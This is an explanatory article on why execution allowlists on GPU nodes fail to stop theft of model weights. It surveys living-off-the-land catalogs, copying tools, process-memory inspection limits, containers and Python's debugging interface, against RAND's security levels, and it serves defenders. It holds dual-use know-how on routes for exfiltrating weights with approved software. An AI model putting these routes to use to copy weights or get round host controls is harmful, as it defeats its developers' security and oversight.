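# Preinstalled tools and the limits of execution allowlists on machine learning hosts

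## Execution allowlists, preinstalled tools and machine learning hosts

An execution allowlist is a set of rules that lets a computer run only approved programs. Older texts call it application whitelisting, and many vendors sell it as application control. Antivirus software, by contrast, lets a program run unless something about it looks harmful. Intruders have often worked by getting a program of their own onto a machine and starting it there, and an allowlist stops them at the second step by blocking unknown programs. *Finding Evil in the Whitelist*, a paper from the SANS Technology Institute, calls allowlisting "extremely effective" at reducing malicious code's chances of running, but adds that new ways around it keep appearing.

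Machine learning hosts are the computers on which people train, study and serve models. A model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, are often the most valuable thing to steal from them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, and the developer can no longer refuse their requests or cut off their account. In a study of how to protect weights from theft, the American research organization RAND (2024) cited a reported cost of $78 million to train GPT-4 and an estimated cost of half a cent or less to run a model per thousand tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes.

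Suppose an intruder has stolen a researcher's login for a GPU node, a server with graphics processors for training or running models. The node has a strict allowlist, which includes Python, because the researchers write their code in it, and the standard tools for copying files between machines. The researcher's account can read the model weights, since loading them is part of the job. The intruder can try to copy the weights elsewhere using only programs the allowlist permits. Whether that succeeds depends on other factors, such as how much data the network lets out and whether anybody is watching.

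In security, living off the land means carrying out an intrusion with software already on the target. *Living off the Local Model* (2026) lists interpreters first among the software that intruders abuse this way, ahead of administration tools and system programs. An interpreter is a program, such as a command shell or Python, that runs instructions it reads as text.

Intruders commonly start with a stolen login. Dell SecureWorks' *Living Off the Land*, an undated post from the years when the security firm still carried Dell's name, reports that in over half of the firm's targeted cases in one year, intruders had come in with stolen credentials and the victim's own remote-access system. The figure is old and covers only one firm's clients, so it is no guide to today's rate, but it does show that intruders can gain a foothold, meaning some ability to act on a host, without using a malicious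 program.

### What the allowlist compares

When a user or process tries to start a program, the operating system first checks the program's file against the allowlist's rules. If no rule approves the file, the system blocks it and usually logs the attempt. An approved program runs with the permissions of whoever started it, and in most cases the allowlist has no further effect on it. Stricter setups also check libraries, the files of shared code that a program loads once it is running.

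The comparison can use several properties of the file. A path rule approves whatever is in a given directory. It takes almost no work to maintain, but it is worth having only if ordinary users cannot write to that directory. A hash rule approves one exact file, identified by a short fingerprint computed from its contents. Tampering changes the fingerprint, but so does every legitimate update, and then somebody has to add the new hash. Signature rules approve any file that carries a valid cryptographic signature from a named publisher. They keep working after updates, but they also approve everything else the publisher has signed, including tools the administrator has never heard of. On Linux, administrators often rely on package origin instead, so the system trusts files that its package manager installed from an approved repository. This is convenient, but it also approves the shells and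 copying tools that come with any distribution.

All of these rules check the identity of the file, not the purpose for which someone runs it. The same copying program, with the same path, hash and signature, can back up an experiment or send the weights to a stranger. In its basic form, the check also doesn't cover the program's arguments (the words after its name that tell it what to do and to which files) or the data the program then reads.

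For most programs, this omission has limited effect, because a program such as a clock can only tell the time, whatever arguments it gets. An interpreter can do far more, because it treats the data it reads as instructions. When a researcher runs a Python script, the operating system starts Python, which is on the list, and Python opens the script as it would any text file. The operating system has not started a second program, so it does not check the list again. Some systems can extend the check to scripts if the interpreter supports this, but approving scripts in advance is much less practical for research code than for some other kinds of work. People write and change research code daily and run it without prior review, so it would need a new approval several times an afternoon.

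The check still has some value because an intruder on an allowlisted host cannot start a compiled program from outside, and many ready-made intrusion tools come in that form. How much this hinders a capable intruder is a harder, empirical question.

### Where "living off the land" comes from

The phrase "living off the land" entered security as advice to attackers, partly because of allowlists. Campbell and Graeber (2013) presented *Living Off the Land* on September 28, 2013, at the hacker conference DerbyCon, to an audience of penetration testers, whom organizations pay to break into their systems. Both speakers had worked on American government red teams, which play the attacker in exercises. Their abstract lists allowlisting, along with antivirus software and intrusion prevention, as something that is "looking for your tools". They proposed using the tools Microsoft already supplies with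 Windows instead of bringing any. They promised to bypass allowlists, record keystrokes, capture network traffic and move to other machines "without introducing a single binary" (compiled program).

Campbell and Graeber relied on PowerSploit, a collection of scripts for PowerShell, the command interpreter that comes with Windows. New code did reach the target, but it arrived as text that an approved interpreter ran. An allowlist that compared only program files therefore had no unfamiliar file to check. This problem existed from the start, and it also applies to Python on a GPU node, which runs a different operating system.

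The credit to the two speakers comes from LOLBAS's *Living Off The Land Binaries and Scripts (and now also Libraries)*, the introductory page of a public catalog of Windows tools. According to the same page, Philip Goh proposed the name "LOLBin" in a Twitter discussion about what to call a program that an attacker can use for something beyond its original purpose. The name was adopted after an internet poll in which 69% voted for it.

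The term "living off the land" has since broadened. Some writers include signed administration tools that the intruder installs, although an allowlist could block those. RAND classes living off the land as a way of running unauthorized code, and its example is a method that strings together fragments of a program already in memory, which is much more technical than misusing a copying tool. *Living Off the Local Model* treats the language models that vendors now build into web browsers, often without the user's knowledge, as preinstalled software that an intruder can exploit. The narrow sense, which covers only software already on the host and on the allowlist, is the useful one for assessing what an allowlist can do.

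### LOLBAS and GTFOBins

Two volunteer projects catalog such software, one for Windows and one for Unix-like systems such as Linux. Attackers and defenders both read these catalogs.

Oddvar Moe is the primary maintainer of LOLBAS, the Windows catalog, according to its introductory page, and told the project's history in a 2018 talk at DerbyCon. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the project's current repository to June 8, 2018. To be listed, a program, script or library must be signed by Microsoft and either come with Windows or be a download from Microsoft. It must also have some "unexpected" function, beyond its intended use, that would help a red team or an advanced persistent threat (a skilled and patient intruder). For instance, a certificate management tool qualifies if it can also download arbitrary files.

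LOLBAS makes one exception to its requirement that a program have an unexpected function, for uses that bypass an allowlist. A compiler is expected to turn source text into a working program. But on a computer whose allowlist approves everything Microsoft has signed, a signed compiler can turn unapproved text into running code, so the allowlist no longer controls what runs. LOLBAS labels such uses "AWL Bypass", where AWL stands for application whitelisting. One entry with this label covers a compiler for web applications and links to a list of programs that Microsoft itself recommends blocking. Defenders can use the category as a list of approved programs to reconsider.

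Each entry also records what privileges the misuse requires. Of the first twelve programs in alphabetical order, eleven need only an ordinary user's account, and one needs a local administrator's. Allowlists and limited user privileges are both sensible, but limiting privileges does little to make up for this gap in an allowlist.

GTFOBins, the Unix catalog, also dates from 2018. *gtfo*, a small search tool for both catalogs, credits GTFOBins to two people with the handles norbemi and cyrus_and. GitPedia's *GTFOBins.github.io* reproduces the project's description of itself as a list of executables that can help somebody "bypass local security restrictions in misconfigured systems". The project's contributor guide requires each entry to give an example of the function at work and the context in which it works.

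| | LOLBAS | GTFOBins |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Windows | Unix-like systems, including Linux |
| Functions | Running and compiling code; downloading, uploading and copying files; surviving a restart or logout; stealing credentials; reading process memory; surveillance; tampering with logs; getting round allowlists | Opening a shell, locally or for a remote party; running single commands; reading and writing files; uploading and downloading; loading libraries; raising privileges; reaching another listed program |
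| Conditions on each entry | Privileges needed, Windows versions | Whether it works for an ordinary user or only with one of three kinds of extra privilege |
| Approximate size, judging by the data files | About 200 entries | Several hundred entries |

The Unix catalog, GTFOBins, is only a partial guide to allowlists because it focuses on "misconfigured" systems. Typically, an administrator has let a user run one harmless-looking program with the powers of root, the all-powerful Unix account. If that program can also open a shell, the user gets a shell with those powers. Three of the four contexts in GTFOBins describe this sort of borrowed privilege: sudo, the standard way to run a command as another user; SUID, a file setting that makes a program run with its owner's powers; and capabilities, a set of finer-grained Linux permissions. The fourth context, "unprivileged", covers what any user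 can do.

On an allowlisted host, an intruder in the researcher's account may have no interest in becoming root, because the account can already read the weights. Many of the catalog's entries show only that a program can display a file. This is a serious leak when the program runs with root privileges, but with the researcher's own privileges it only opens files the researcher could already open. The catalog has no category for allowlist bypass, so a defender who wants to know which entries matter on such a host has to go through the functions one by one, starting with those that run code or move data.

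The GTFOBins format has a field that records whether a function can handle arbitrary binary data or only text. Several programs in the catalog can reveal a file only through an error message, sometimes only its first line. That is enough to expose a password, but not to copy model weights, which are large binary files and useless if garbled. A long list of matches between the catalog and a host's installed software therefore overstates the danger to the weights. The catalog can also understate the danger, because it covers general Unix programs, and a specialized machine learning tool's absence from it does not show that the tool is safe.

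### What is on a GPU node

A typical GPU node is a Linux server with several graphics processors, often eight, and a fast network connection to its neighbors. It needs a driver for the processors and libraries that do arithmetic on them. The next layer is Python, with a framework such as PyTorch that researchers use to define and train models. A scheduler, commonly Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns work to the node. The node also has the usual Linux server tools, including shells, a remote-login service, archiving and copying tools, and often a client for cloud storage. A machine that has to fetch datasets and store results many times a day has a legitimate use for nearly all of these tools.

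Two practices in machine learning make an allowlist harder to write for these hosts than for an office computer. First, teams usually package their software in containers, which carry their own copies of Python, the libraries and the small system tools. The host's package manager did not install those files, so a rule based on package origin does not cover them, and the administrator must either approve each container some other way or make an exception for all of them. Second, modern frameworks generate code for a particular model and processor during the run, compile it and load the result, sometimes within seconds. A check on libraries would therefore have to handle files that did not exist when the list was written.

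Who logs in to a machine learning host depends on the work it does. On a research cluster, researchers generally connect to a shared entry machine, request processors from the scheduler and then work on the assigned node through a shell or a notebook, which is a web page for writing and running Python piece by piece. During a large training run, the people logged in to the nodes are more often the engineers who keep it running. A node that serves a finished model to customers may need no human logins for weeks, since the scheduler starts the serving program and restarts it when it fails. Administrators can reach all of these machines, and so can service accounts, the identities under which automated programs run.

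The weights can be stored in several places at once. They are kept long term in shared storage, a file system or object store that many nodes can reach over the network. When a job starts, a program reads the weights from there into the node's main memory, then copies them into the memory of the graphics processors, which do the computation. During training, the weights change at every step, and the program periodically saves a checkpoint to storage, a snapshot from which the run can resume after a failure. Checkpoints usually also include the training algorithm's working numbers, so they can be several times the size of the weights alone. Many teams also keep a copy of the weights on the node's local disk to shorten loading times. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among the known routes to theft.

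Which of these places matters most depends partly on the model's size. RAND reports that frontier models, the most capable of their time, reach terabytes. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes. A node with eight processors, each with 141 gigabytes of memory, can hold about 1.1 terabytes, so a model of that size has to be spread over at least two nodes, and an intruder who reads the processor memory of one node gets only part of it. Shared storage holds the whole model, and the researcher has everyday reasons to use their account to read from it.

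Each place has its own permissions. On shared storage, file permissions or storage credentials determine who can read the weights. In main memory, the operating system controls which processes may inspect one another, and ordinary users usually cannot inspect another user's processes. The driver and the operating system together control access to processor memory. An execution allowlist sets none of these permissions and affects only which programs can use them.

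### The attackers in RAND's security levels

How much the limits of execution allowlists matter depends on who the intruder is. RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, SL1 to SL5, and defined each by the strongest attacker it should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL2 should stop professionals looking for an easy target.

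SL3 should stop cybercrime syndicates and insiders, a category that covers well-known criminal hacking groups, industrial spies, well-resourced terrorist organizations and disgruntled employees. RAND groups insiders with outsiders because defending against either takes a similar investment. It also notes that measures against insiders work against somebody who can pass for one. The intruder using the researcher's stolen account can pass for an insider, so these measures apply to that case too.

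SL4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber-capable institutions, which include many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups. A standard operation is the kind that such an institution can carry out more than a hundred times a year. The definition of SL5 is more cautious and covers a system that "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of the few operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from the national security community.

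RAND first includes strict allowlisting in its benchmarks at SL4, and says it applies especially to sandboxes, the closed-off environments in which people run code they do not trust. It lists allowlisting under supply chain security, beside a standard for proving how software was built. This placement makes sense because an allowlist checks where a program came from. The measures that deal directly with copying are in another part of the benchmarks and begin at SL3, where authorized users can reach the weights only through an interface designed to make copying harder. Under that restriction, the stolen account in the opening case could not have opened the weight files.

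The benchmarks are based on interviews with about thirty experts, who disagreed most about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. At SL4 and SL5, they disagreed most about the measures that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

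## What approved software on a GPU node can already do with weights

A GPU node has hundreds of approved programs, but an intruder who wants the weights needs only four functions from them: reading files, sending data over a network, reading another process's memory and running arbitrary instructions. The first three also depend on permissions, so an administrator can either remove a program or withdraw the permission it uses, with very different results.

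### Reading files

A Linux server barely works without shells and the basic utilities that list, display, copy and compress files, because startup scripts, the scheduler and researchers' job scripts all call them. Weights are usually stored in ordinary files, and these utilities can copy any file that the account running them can read.

On Linux, every file has an owner and a group, and its mode specifies separately what the owner, the group and everyone else may do with it. Shared clusters often put a project's members in one group and let that group read the whole project directory. This is convenient, but it also lets anyone who steals one member's login read the directory. To prevent this, the administrator can make a service account the owner of the weight files and remove the researchers' group's access. Object stores control access through credentials, with a role attached to a person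 or a node that lists the stores that person or node can read and write.

RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends such role-based limits, as well as keeping weights on servers and encrypting them in storage and in transit. Encryption in storage helps if an attacker steals a disk or controls an account that cannot obtain the key, but not if the attacker uses a researcher's stolen login, because the system decrypts the weights for that account.

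### Sending data over a network

Curl, rsync, ssh and cloud storage clients can all send data as well as receive it, though people tend to think of curl as a download tool and ssh as a way to log in. Curl transfers data over web protocols. It fetches packages and datasets and lets health checks query other services. Rsync copies whole directories and can skip whatever has not changed, which suits large datasets. Ssh provides remote login and file copying. Cloud storage clients move datasets in and results out.

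All four programs need a network route to the destination and something at the other end that accepts the data. A firewall at the edge of the cluster or a network policy in the scheduler can control the route. If neither allows a connection to an outside address, none of the programs can send data there.

Cloud storage is harder to restrict with firewall rules based on addresses, because a provider's customers commonly reach its storage service at the same ones. A rule that allows traffic to the company's own storage may also allow traffic to another customer's. Limiting the credentials on the node doesn't prevent this, because an intruder can bring credentials for another account. The allowlist won't block those credentials, since they are text and it checks only programs. The administrator needs a rule that names the permitted accounts or stores as well as the addresses. The large providers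 offer such rules for private connections to their services.

### Reading another process's memory

A debugger attaches to a running program and displays or changes what is in its memory. A profiler measures where a program spends its time. Engineers want both when a training run hangs or slows down, since restarting the run to look for the cause can waste hours on expensive hardware. A debugger also gives an intruder a second way to reach the weights when their account cannot open the files, because a running model has the weights in memory.

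Linux originally let users examine the memory of any of their own processes, which the kernel documentation's *Yama* page calls a "particularly troubling weakness". The page gives the example of an attacker who compromises a chat program and then extracts credentials from the same user's browser and remote-login sessions.

The manual page *ptrace(2)* lists the checks the kernel now makes before one process can inspect another. A process can always inspect itself. To inspect another process, it must have the same user and group identity as the target or hold the tracing capability, one of Linux's finer-grained permissions. The target must also be "dumpable", unless the inspecting process has that capability. A program can turn this attribute off for itself, as ssh's key-holding program does. Finally, the kernel applies the rules of any security modules the administrator has enabled, such as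 Yama, whose four settings control who may attach to a running process.

| Yama setting | Who may attach | What engineers can still do |
|---|---|---|
| 0, classic | Any process of the same user, if the target is dumpable | Debug any of their own jobs |
| 1, restricted (the default where Yama is installed) | A process to its own descendants, or a debugger that the target has named | Start a program under a debugger; use crash handlers |
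| 2, administrators only | Processes with the tracing capability | Ask an administrator |
| 3, none | Nobody, until the machine restarts | Use logs and tools that do not attach |

Setting 1 blocks the kernel documentation's example of a chat program attaching to a browser, because the chat program did not start the browser. On a GPU node, it generally stops a researcher's login session from attaching to a job that the scheduler started, because the job is not a descendant of that session.

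Yama has two gaps that matter on these hosts. First, it restricts only the stronger of the kernel's two access checks, which applies to attaching to a process and changing its memory. Reading a process's environment variables, the named settings it received at startup, requires only the weaker check. Teams often pass storage credentials to jobs this way, so another process of the same user may be able to read them even at setting 3. Switching off the dumpable attribute protects against this, as does keeping long-lived credentials out of the environment.

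Second, *ptrace(2)* warns that creating a user namespace "effectively removes" the protection of Yama settings 1 and 2. A user namespace is a compartment with its own set of user identities, and the user who creates one holds every capability over the processes inside it, including the one for tracing. Container systems that run without root often rely on user namespaces. Administrators who adopt such a system for safety may therefore weaken a cluster's limits on process inspection without changing the Yama setting.

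How much these limits on memory inspection protect the weights depends on which account runs the process that has loaded them. On a serving node, the model usually runs under a service account, and the identity check alone stops an ordinary user from reading its memory. On a research cluster, the scheduler normally runs each job as the researcher who submitted it. An intruder with that researcher's login doesn't need to inspect memory, because they can submit a job that loads the weights normally. Strict inspection settings are still worth having there, mainly to protect credentials and other people's jobs.

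GPU profilers need a separate permission to read performance counters, which record the processor's activity. According to NVIDIA's support page *ERR_NVGPUCTRPERM*, the company's drivers began to deny ordinary users access to these counters after a November 2018 security notice about side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect evidence such as this activity data. The counters do not contain the weights, so they are much less dangerous than a debugger attached to the model.

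Until recently, administrators could either restrict GPU profiling to themselves or allow it for everybody. From driver R610, they can grant it to one user or group, although the grant applies to every GPU that the user can already reach. If the older setting allows everybody, it overrides these grants. *How-To Enable NVIDIA GPU Performance Counters for Non-Admin Users* (Kambli, 2026) is a guide from the GPU cloud company Crusoe that shows customers how to lift the restriction. Clusters whose administrators followed similar advice years ago may still have it lifted.

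### What containers add

A container is a set of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the host. It typically has its own file tree, process list and network setup, but it shares the host's kernel. It can therefore restrict a program by hiding parts of the host from it or by blocking some of its system calls, which are requests to the kernel.

The container system Docker blocks about 44 of more than 300 system calls by default and withholds the tracing capability. On newer kernels, it allows the two calls that read and write another process's memory, although its documentation still lists them as blocked. Docker had blocked them, along with the main tracing call, because of a flaw that Linux fixed in version 4.8. It later allowed the main tracing call again, and clubby789's *Enable `process_vm_readv` and `process_vm_writev` for kernel > 4.8* then did the same for the other two.

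Withholding the capability still helps, but it only removes the exemption from the kernel's identity check. Two processes run by the same user in the same container pass that check anyway, and whether one may attach to the other then depends on Yama. Engineers sometimes restore the capability to debug inside a container. jvns.ca's *why strace doesnt work in docker* (2020) found in Docker's source code that this also makes the system-call filter allow the calls used for process inspection.

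Kubernetes groups containers into pods, and the containers in a pod normally have separate process lists. An administrator can merge the lists so that a helper container can troubleshoot the main one. Kubernetes' *Share Process Namespace between Containers in a Pod* warns that each container can then see the others' processes, including passwords in their arguments or environment variables, and can reach the others' files. Only ordinary Unix permissions protect this information, so little separation remains if a model server and a troubleshooting container run as the same user.

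Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards* define three policies. The loosest, Privileged, restricts nothing. Baseline forbids a pod to share the host's process list or network, mount the host's directories or add the tracing capability. The strictest, Restricted, also requires programs to run without root and to give up every capability except the one that lets them use low-numbered network ports.

Even the Restricted policy allows persistent volumes, the usual way to attach shared storage to a pod, so a job that needs the weights can still mount them. Neither policy limits outgoing connections, so a pod can connect to any address the cluster can reach unless somebody adds a network policy. Containers isolate a job well from the host and from other jobs, but they do little to separate it from the data its owner gave it.

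### Python and its machine learning libraries

The node needs Python to run the researchers' code, but Python can also do whatever else someone programs it to do. The Linux kernel documentation's *Executability check* uses it as the example of a risky interpreter because Python scripts on a server can make arbitrary system calls and access arbitrary files. The scripts have the permissions of the account that runs them, and the kernel places the same restrictions on them as on any other program.

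Machine learning libraries make the work even easier. PyTorch's documentation page *Distributed Checkpoint* (2022, updated July 2026) describes the standard way to save a model spread over many processors. Each process writes its share of the model to at least one file. A later job can load the checkpoint on a different arrangement of machines, so someone with all the files does not need to reproduce the original cluster. The caller chooses the destination, which can be a directory, a file or a key in a storage service.

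PyTorch can also save in the background while training continues. By default, it first copies the state from the GPUs into main memory so that further training cannot change what it saves. Each process copies only its own share. During the save, the rules on inspecting main memory therefore matter for the weights, even on a node that otherwise keeps them on its GPUs.

Some libraries also handle the transfer. The checkpoint module of PhysicsNeMo, a Python library for models of physical systems, can gather the pieces of a distributed model and save to local disks or remote stores (NVIDIA, *Source code for physicsnemo.utils.checkpoint*). A training program that uses it can send weights to a remote store without starting curl, rsync or a cloud client.

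Recent versions of Python can do things that used to require a debugger. *PEP 768* (Galindo Salgado, Wozniski and Stojanovic, 2024) proposed an interface, adopted in Python 3.14, that lets one process make a running Python process execute a script at the next safe moment. Earlier tools had to inject code with a system debugger, which could crash the program. Python 3.15 adds a sampling profiler to the standard library, according to its release notes, and Zaczyński explains in a tutorial that the profiler can attach to a live process if the user has the right permissions.

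Galindo Salgado and colleagues argue that their Python debugging interface creates no new security problem, because only a process that can already write to the target's memory can use it. The argument holds for permissions, since Linux applies the same kernel checks, including Yama's. It is weaker for an allowlist, because an administrator who left the debugger off the list to prevent attachment gives users another way to attach by upgrading Python.

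An organization can disable the interface when it builds Python or when it starts a program. Python's audit hooks, which report sensitive operations as they happen, can also record or refuse each use. The startup setting applies to the target process, so it protects a server that an administrator launches but not a job that the intruder launches from the stolen account. A build without the interface is harder to impose on research clusters, where containers bring their own copies of Python.

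### Removing the tools, then removing the permissions

The research node from the opening case has all the tools described so far. The table shows what each one does in ordinary use, assuming the account has the required permissions.

| Tool | Reads files | Reads another process's memory | Sends data over a network | Runs arbitrary instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shell and file utilities | Yes | Limited: some process details appear as files | Some shells | Yes |
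| Curl | Yes, to upload them | No | Yes | No |
| Rsync | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ssh and its copying tools | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, on the remote machine |
| Cloud storage client | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Debugger | Yes | Yes | Some | Yes |
| GPU profiler | No | No, only records of activity | No | No |
| Python with its libraries | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Permission needed** | File ownership or storage credentials | Matching identity or tracing capability | Network route and an account at the other end | None beyond permission to start the interpreter |

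If the administrator takes curl, rsync and the debugger off the allowlist, every column still has a "yes" because Python supplies all four functions. The stolen account can still reach the same weights and destinations. The intruder may have to write a short program instead of using a ready-made tool, and defenders have fewer programs to watch, but the researchers lose three tools they use every week.

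The alternative is to keep all the tools and change the permissions. A service account owns the weight files and runs the model, and researchers send it requests. Researchers' accounts cannot open the files. They also cannot inspect the service's memory, because they have a different identity from the service account and lack the tracing capability. Their storage credentials cover datasets and a results directory, and the node can reach only the scheduler, internal storage and an internal copy of the software repositories over the network.

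Python can still run any instructions the intruder types. But the kernel denies any program the intruder runs access to the weight files, whether it is Python, rsync or something the intruder wrote. It also blocks access to the service's memory and connections to outside addresses. Three columns of the table are now empty for the weights, although every program is still on the allowlist.

Even with this protection, an administrator's stolen login still gives access to everything, and a kernel flaw may do the same. The service that answers researchers' requests must also allow only a narrow set of operations. RAND points out that code returning a single weight on request is enough to extract the whole model if someone runs it often enough. Code that lets an engineer run the model with a loss function (the formula that scores the model's output) of their choice is also enough.

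One of the designs RAND recommends for researchers who adapt a model has two functions. One accepts inputs and returns the final layer's results, and the other accepts gradients, the correction signals used in training, and returns the gradients for the inputs. These functions are enough for some kinds of fine-tuning but not for examining the middle of the network. RAND acknowledges that popular debugging and interpretability software fails its requirements because it gives full access to the weights. Organizations that remove this access have to rewrite some of their research tools or do that work under other controls, such as caps on the data that leaves the host. Another possible control is confidential computing, which protects data in memory while a program uses it.

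### Authorized use by the wrong person

On the unmodified research node, an intruder using the researcher's account can reach the weights without making the system do anything its rules forbid. The researcher is allowed to log in, start Python, load the model and save a checkpoint, so the intruder can do the same. A software update cannot fix this, since no program has malfunctioned.

An extra copy of a model's weights is unremarkable on a cluster that already copies so much data for legitimate reasons. Suppose a training run saves an eight-terabyte checkpoint every three hours, or 64 terabytes a day. Copying a model with two terabytes of weights would add about 3% to the data written that day. Sending the copy outside the organization would be more unusual, but copying it to another directory or server inside the cluster would look like ordinary research work.

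At SL2 in RAND's security benchmarks, the whole relevant development team may have access to the weights. RAND expects that researchers may make untracked copies on other servers, and asks the organization to either prevent copies that break its rules or search for them regularly. From SL3 up, researchers can no longer copy the weights on their own initiative. At SL3, RAND rules out direct read access because it "enables trivial copying", and limits the ability to copy the weights to 20 people. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy.

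The experts RAND consulted disagreed about how far to reduce access to the weights. Some were sure the weights could not be secure unless the number of authorized people fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The number cannot fall to zero, because a training job has to read and write the complete weights, and somebody has to be able to start it, change its code and repair it when it fails.

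The same account usually gives an intruder access to more than weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the earlier framework to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, which are spread across source code, documents and people's memories, and some of which a person could learn by glancing at a screen. The researcher's account can read much of that source code, which the researcher needs in order to work. An intruder may be able to learn a training method even from a program that can display only a few lines of text.

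## The case for keeping the allowlist and shortening it

Defenders of execution allowlists on machine learning hosts argue that an allowlist still stops most of the software intruders bring with them, even if an approved program may copy weights. They add that each program an administrator removes from the list leaves an intruder with fewer and more conspicuous choices. On this view, the main problem with a typical GPU node's list is that it is too long. Most of the programs on it came with the Linux distribution, and nobody has since checked which ones the node needs.

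### What intruders can no longer bring

An allowlist blocks the ready-made compiled programs that intruders commonly use as implants, miners and tunnelling tools, even if no security company has seen those programs before. An implant keeps taking instructions from outside even after the owner of the stolen login changes the password, so intruders who want to stay on a host for months often install one. Intruders who want the graphics processors rather than the weights install a miner, which earns cryptocurrency on the victim's hardware, as happened on Tesla's cloud systems in a 2018 case that RAND cites. Tunnelling tools carry an intruder's traffic inside a connection that the firewall permits, which lets the intruder reach machines with no direct link to the internet.

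Antivirus software is weakest against unfamiliar programs. In *Guide to Application Whitelisting*, published by the American standards agency NIST, Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) argue that attackers increasingly tailor malware to each target, so products that look for known malware miss much of it. They conclude that a well-configured allowlist can stop most malware from running, but note that most allowlisting products check files in storage and do not protect programs already in memory.

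An allowlist hinders unskilled attackers most. RAND points out that public attack toolkits let people with extremely limited expertise search systems for known weaknesses, and these people have few alternatives if the toolkit's programs won't run. A skilled intruder can write an implant in Python, and may not need a new program for tunnelling because ssh can forward other traffic through a login connection unless the administrator disables this.

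Blocked programs also leave evidence. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, recommends logging every allowed and blocked attempt to run a program, with the file's name, the time and the user. On a node that only serves a finished model, nobody should be starting anything unfamiliar, so a single blocked attempt justifies calling the account's owner. Sedgewick and colleagues suggest taking the hash of any file that turns out to be malicious and using the allowlisting software to look for the same file on other hosts. On a cluster with thousands of nearly identical nodes, that is much faster than inspecting them one at a time.

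### Who recommends allowlists, and for which machines

Under RAND's "strict" allowlisting at SL4, only trusted applications may run on devices with access. Staff can add an application only after a thorough security review establishes that it has no significant vulnerabilities. They keep revising the list and remove applications they come to suspect. SL3 has a weaker version, in which the organization keeps an inventory of its software and blocks programs that it knows to be a problem or that make its policies hard to enforce.

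Reviewing listed programs for vulnerabilities addresses a real weakness of allowlists. CERT NZ's *Enable application control* warns that a vulnerable program on the list gives an attacker an easy path, and it therefore recommends other controls alongside the list. But the review does not check whether a program could copy weights, so a copying tool without vulnerabilities would pass.

RAND's emphasis on sandboxes suits allowlisting, because a sandbox usually has one narrow job and its list can be short. Allowlisting is harder on GPU nodes. RAND expects that popular machine learning platforms would fail a strict review because they have so many dependencies (other packages they need to run), and it cites the December 2022 compromise of a PyTorch dependency. Securing such a platform, or building a replacement in-house, would take "a very significant effort". RAND allows an exception to the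 review for an important business need, which a laboratory that trains its models in PyTorch plainly has. The laboratory's strict allowlist would then begin with an exception for some of the most complicated software on the node.

Sedgewick and colleagues consider allowlists generally infeasible on machines that nobody manages centrally, such as those in a home office, but strongly recommend them for high-risk hosts where security matters more than unrestricted use. For everything in between, they advise a risk assessment, and they find allowlists most practical where the workload is consistent. A research cluster does not fit these categories well, because it is centrally managed and holds valuable data but runs different code every day. A serving node is much closer to their example of a public kiosk that runs only a web browser and security software.

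ASD (2011) first published its guidance on application control in June of that year and still calls it one of the most effective ways to secure a system. It is one of the Essential Eight, a set of basic measures with three maturity levels. ASD's *Application control*, a template for government security plans, lists it as required on workstations from level one, on internet-facing servers from level two, and on internal servers only at level three. Government bodies under Australia's protective security policy must reach level two, so a department could meet its minimum while running a GPU cluster on its internal network without an allowlist.

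ASD will retire the Essential Eight within two years, according to iTnews' *ASD to retire Essential Eight cyber security framework within next two years*. ASD has begun publishing a new series, the ASD Essentials, with separate chapters for office IT, industrial systems and the cloud.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes an allowlist, one of more than 100 security controls the company introduced when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic reports that the allowlist and software that watches devices for suspicious behavior together block "less sophisticated malware" on "Anthropic devices". It presents the allowlist as a defense against the compromise of employee devices, such as laptops and phones. The security standard it was trying to meet covers criminal groups, corporate spies and basic insiders, but not nation-state attackers.

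Anthropic makes no claim here about GPU nodes, and its experience should not count as evidence that an allowlist protects weights on them. An allowlist on researchers' laptops may still help indirectly by stopping some of the malware that steals logins, which an intruder could later use on a node. It does not stop a researcher from typing a password into a fake login page. To protect the weights themselves, Anthropic relies on other measures, including limits on how fast data can leave and a second person's approval for access.

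### How administrators shorten a list

Suppose thirty approved programs on a node can send data over the network. If an administrator removes twenty-nine of them, an intruder can still send data with the last one, but the administrator has only that one left to configure, patch and monitor. Each removal reduces this work, although an intruder loses an ability only when the last program that provides it is removed.

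The length of the list depends largely on how the administrator draws it up. Sedgewick and colleagues describe two methods. One starts from vendors' records of known good applications and adds the organization's own. The other scans a clean host, one that no user has logged in to, and approves everything on it. Scanning is quick, but on a GPU node it approves every preinstalled debugger and copying tool. In its *Information Security Manual*, ASD (2026) considers it more secure to work out which programs the organization needs than to approve those already on the machine.

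Audit mode helps administrators find out which programs a host needs. In this mode, the allowlisting software logs programs that are not on the list but lets them run. After some weeks, the administrator can see which programs the scheduler, the monitoring system and the researchers' job scripts start. The log will miss tools that engineers need only in an emergency, so it is not enough on its own to decide which programs to remove from the list.

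**Smaller operating systems.** ASD advises organizations to remove components and services they do not need, and to build servers from a standard image that they review at least once a year. At SL4, RAND goes further and calls for systems with far fewer features than usual. One of its examples is Bottlerocket, a Linux system that Amazon designed for running containers. It has no package manager, and its optional login shell sits in a separate container. RAND also favors such systems because they produce less noise in monitoring, so the security team can investigate anything unexpected.

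Deleting a program and leaving it off the allowlist protect against different things. If the administrator deletes rsync but keeps it on the allowlist, an intruder can upload another copy and run it. Leaving rsync off the host's list is not enough on its own either, because a container may still contain a copy that the list does not cover.

A small host system achieves little if every container on it carries a full Linux distribution. Engineers can avoid this by making two container images, the packaged file systems from which containers start. The build image has compilers, package installers and tools for fetching source code. Engineers build the software there, then copy only the finished program and its libraries into the run image. Only the run image reaches the node, and some run images have no shell.

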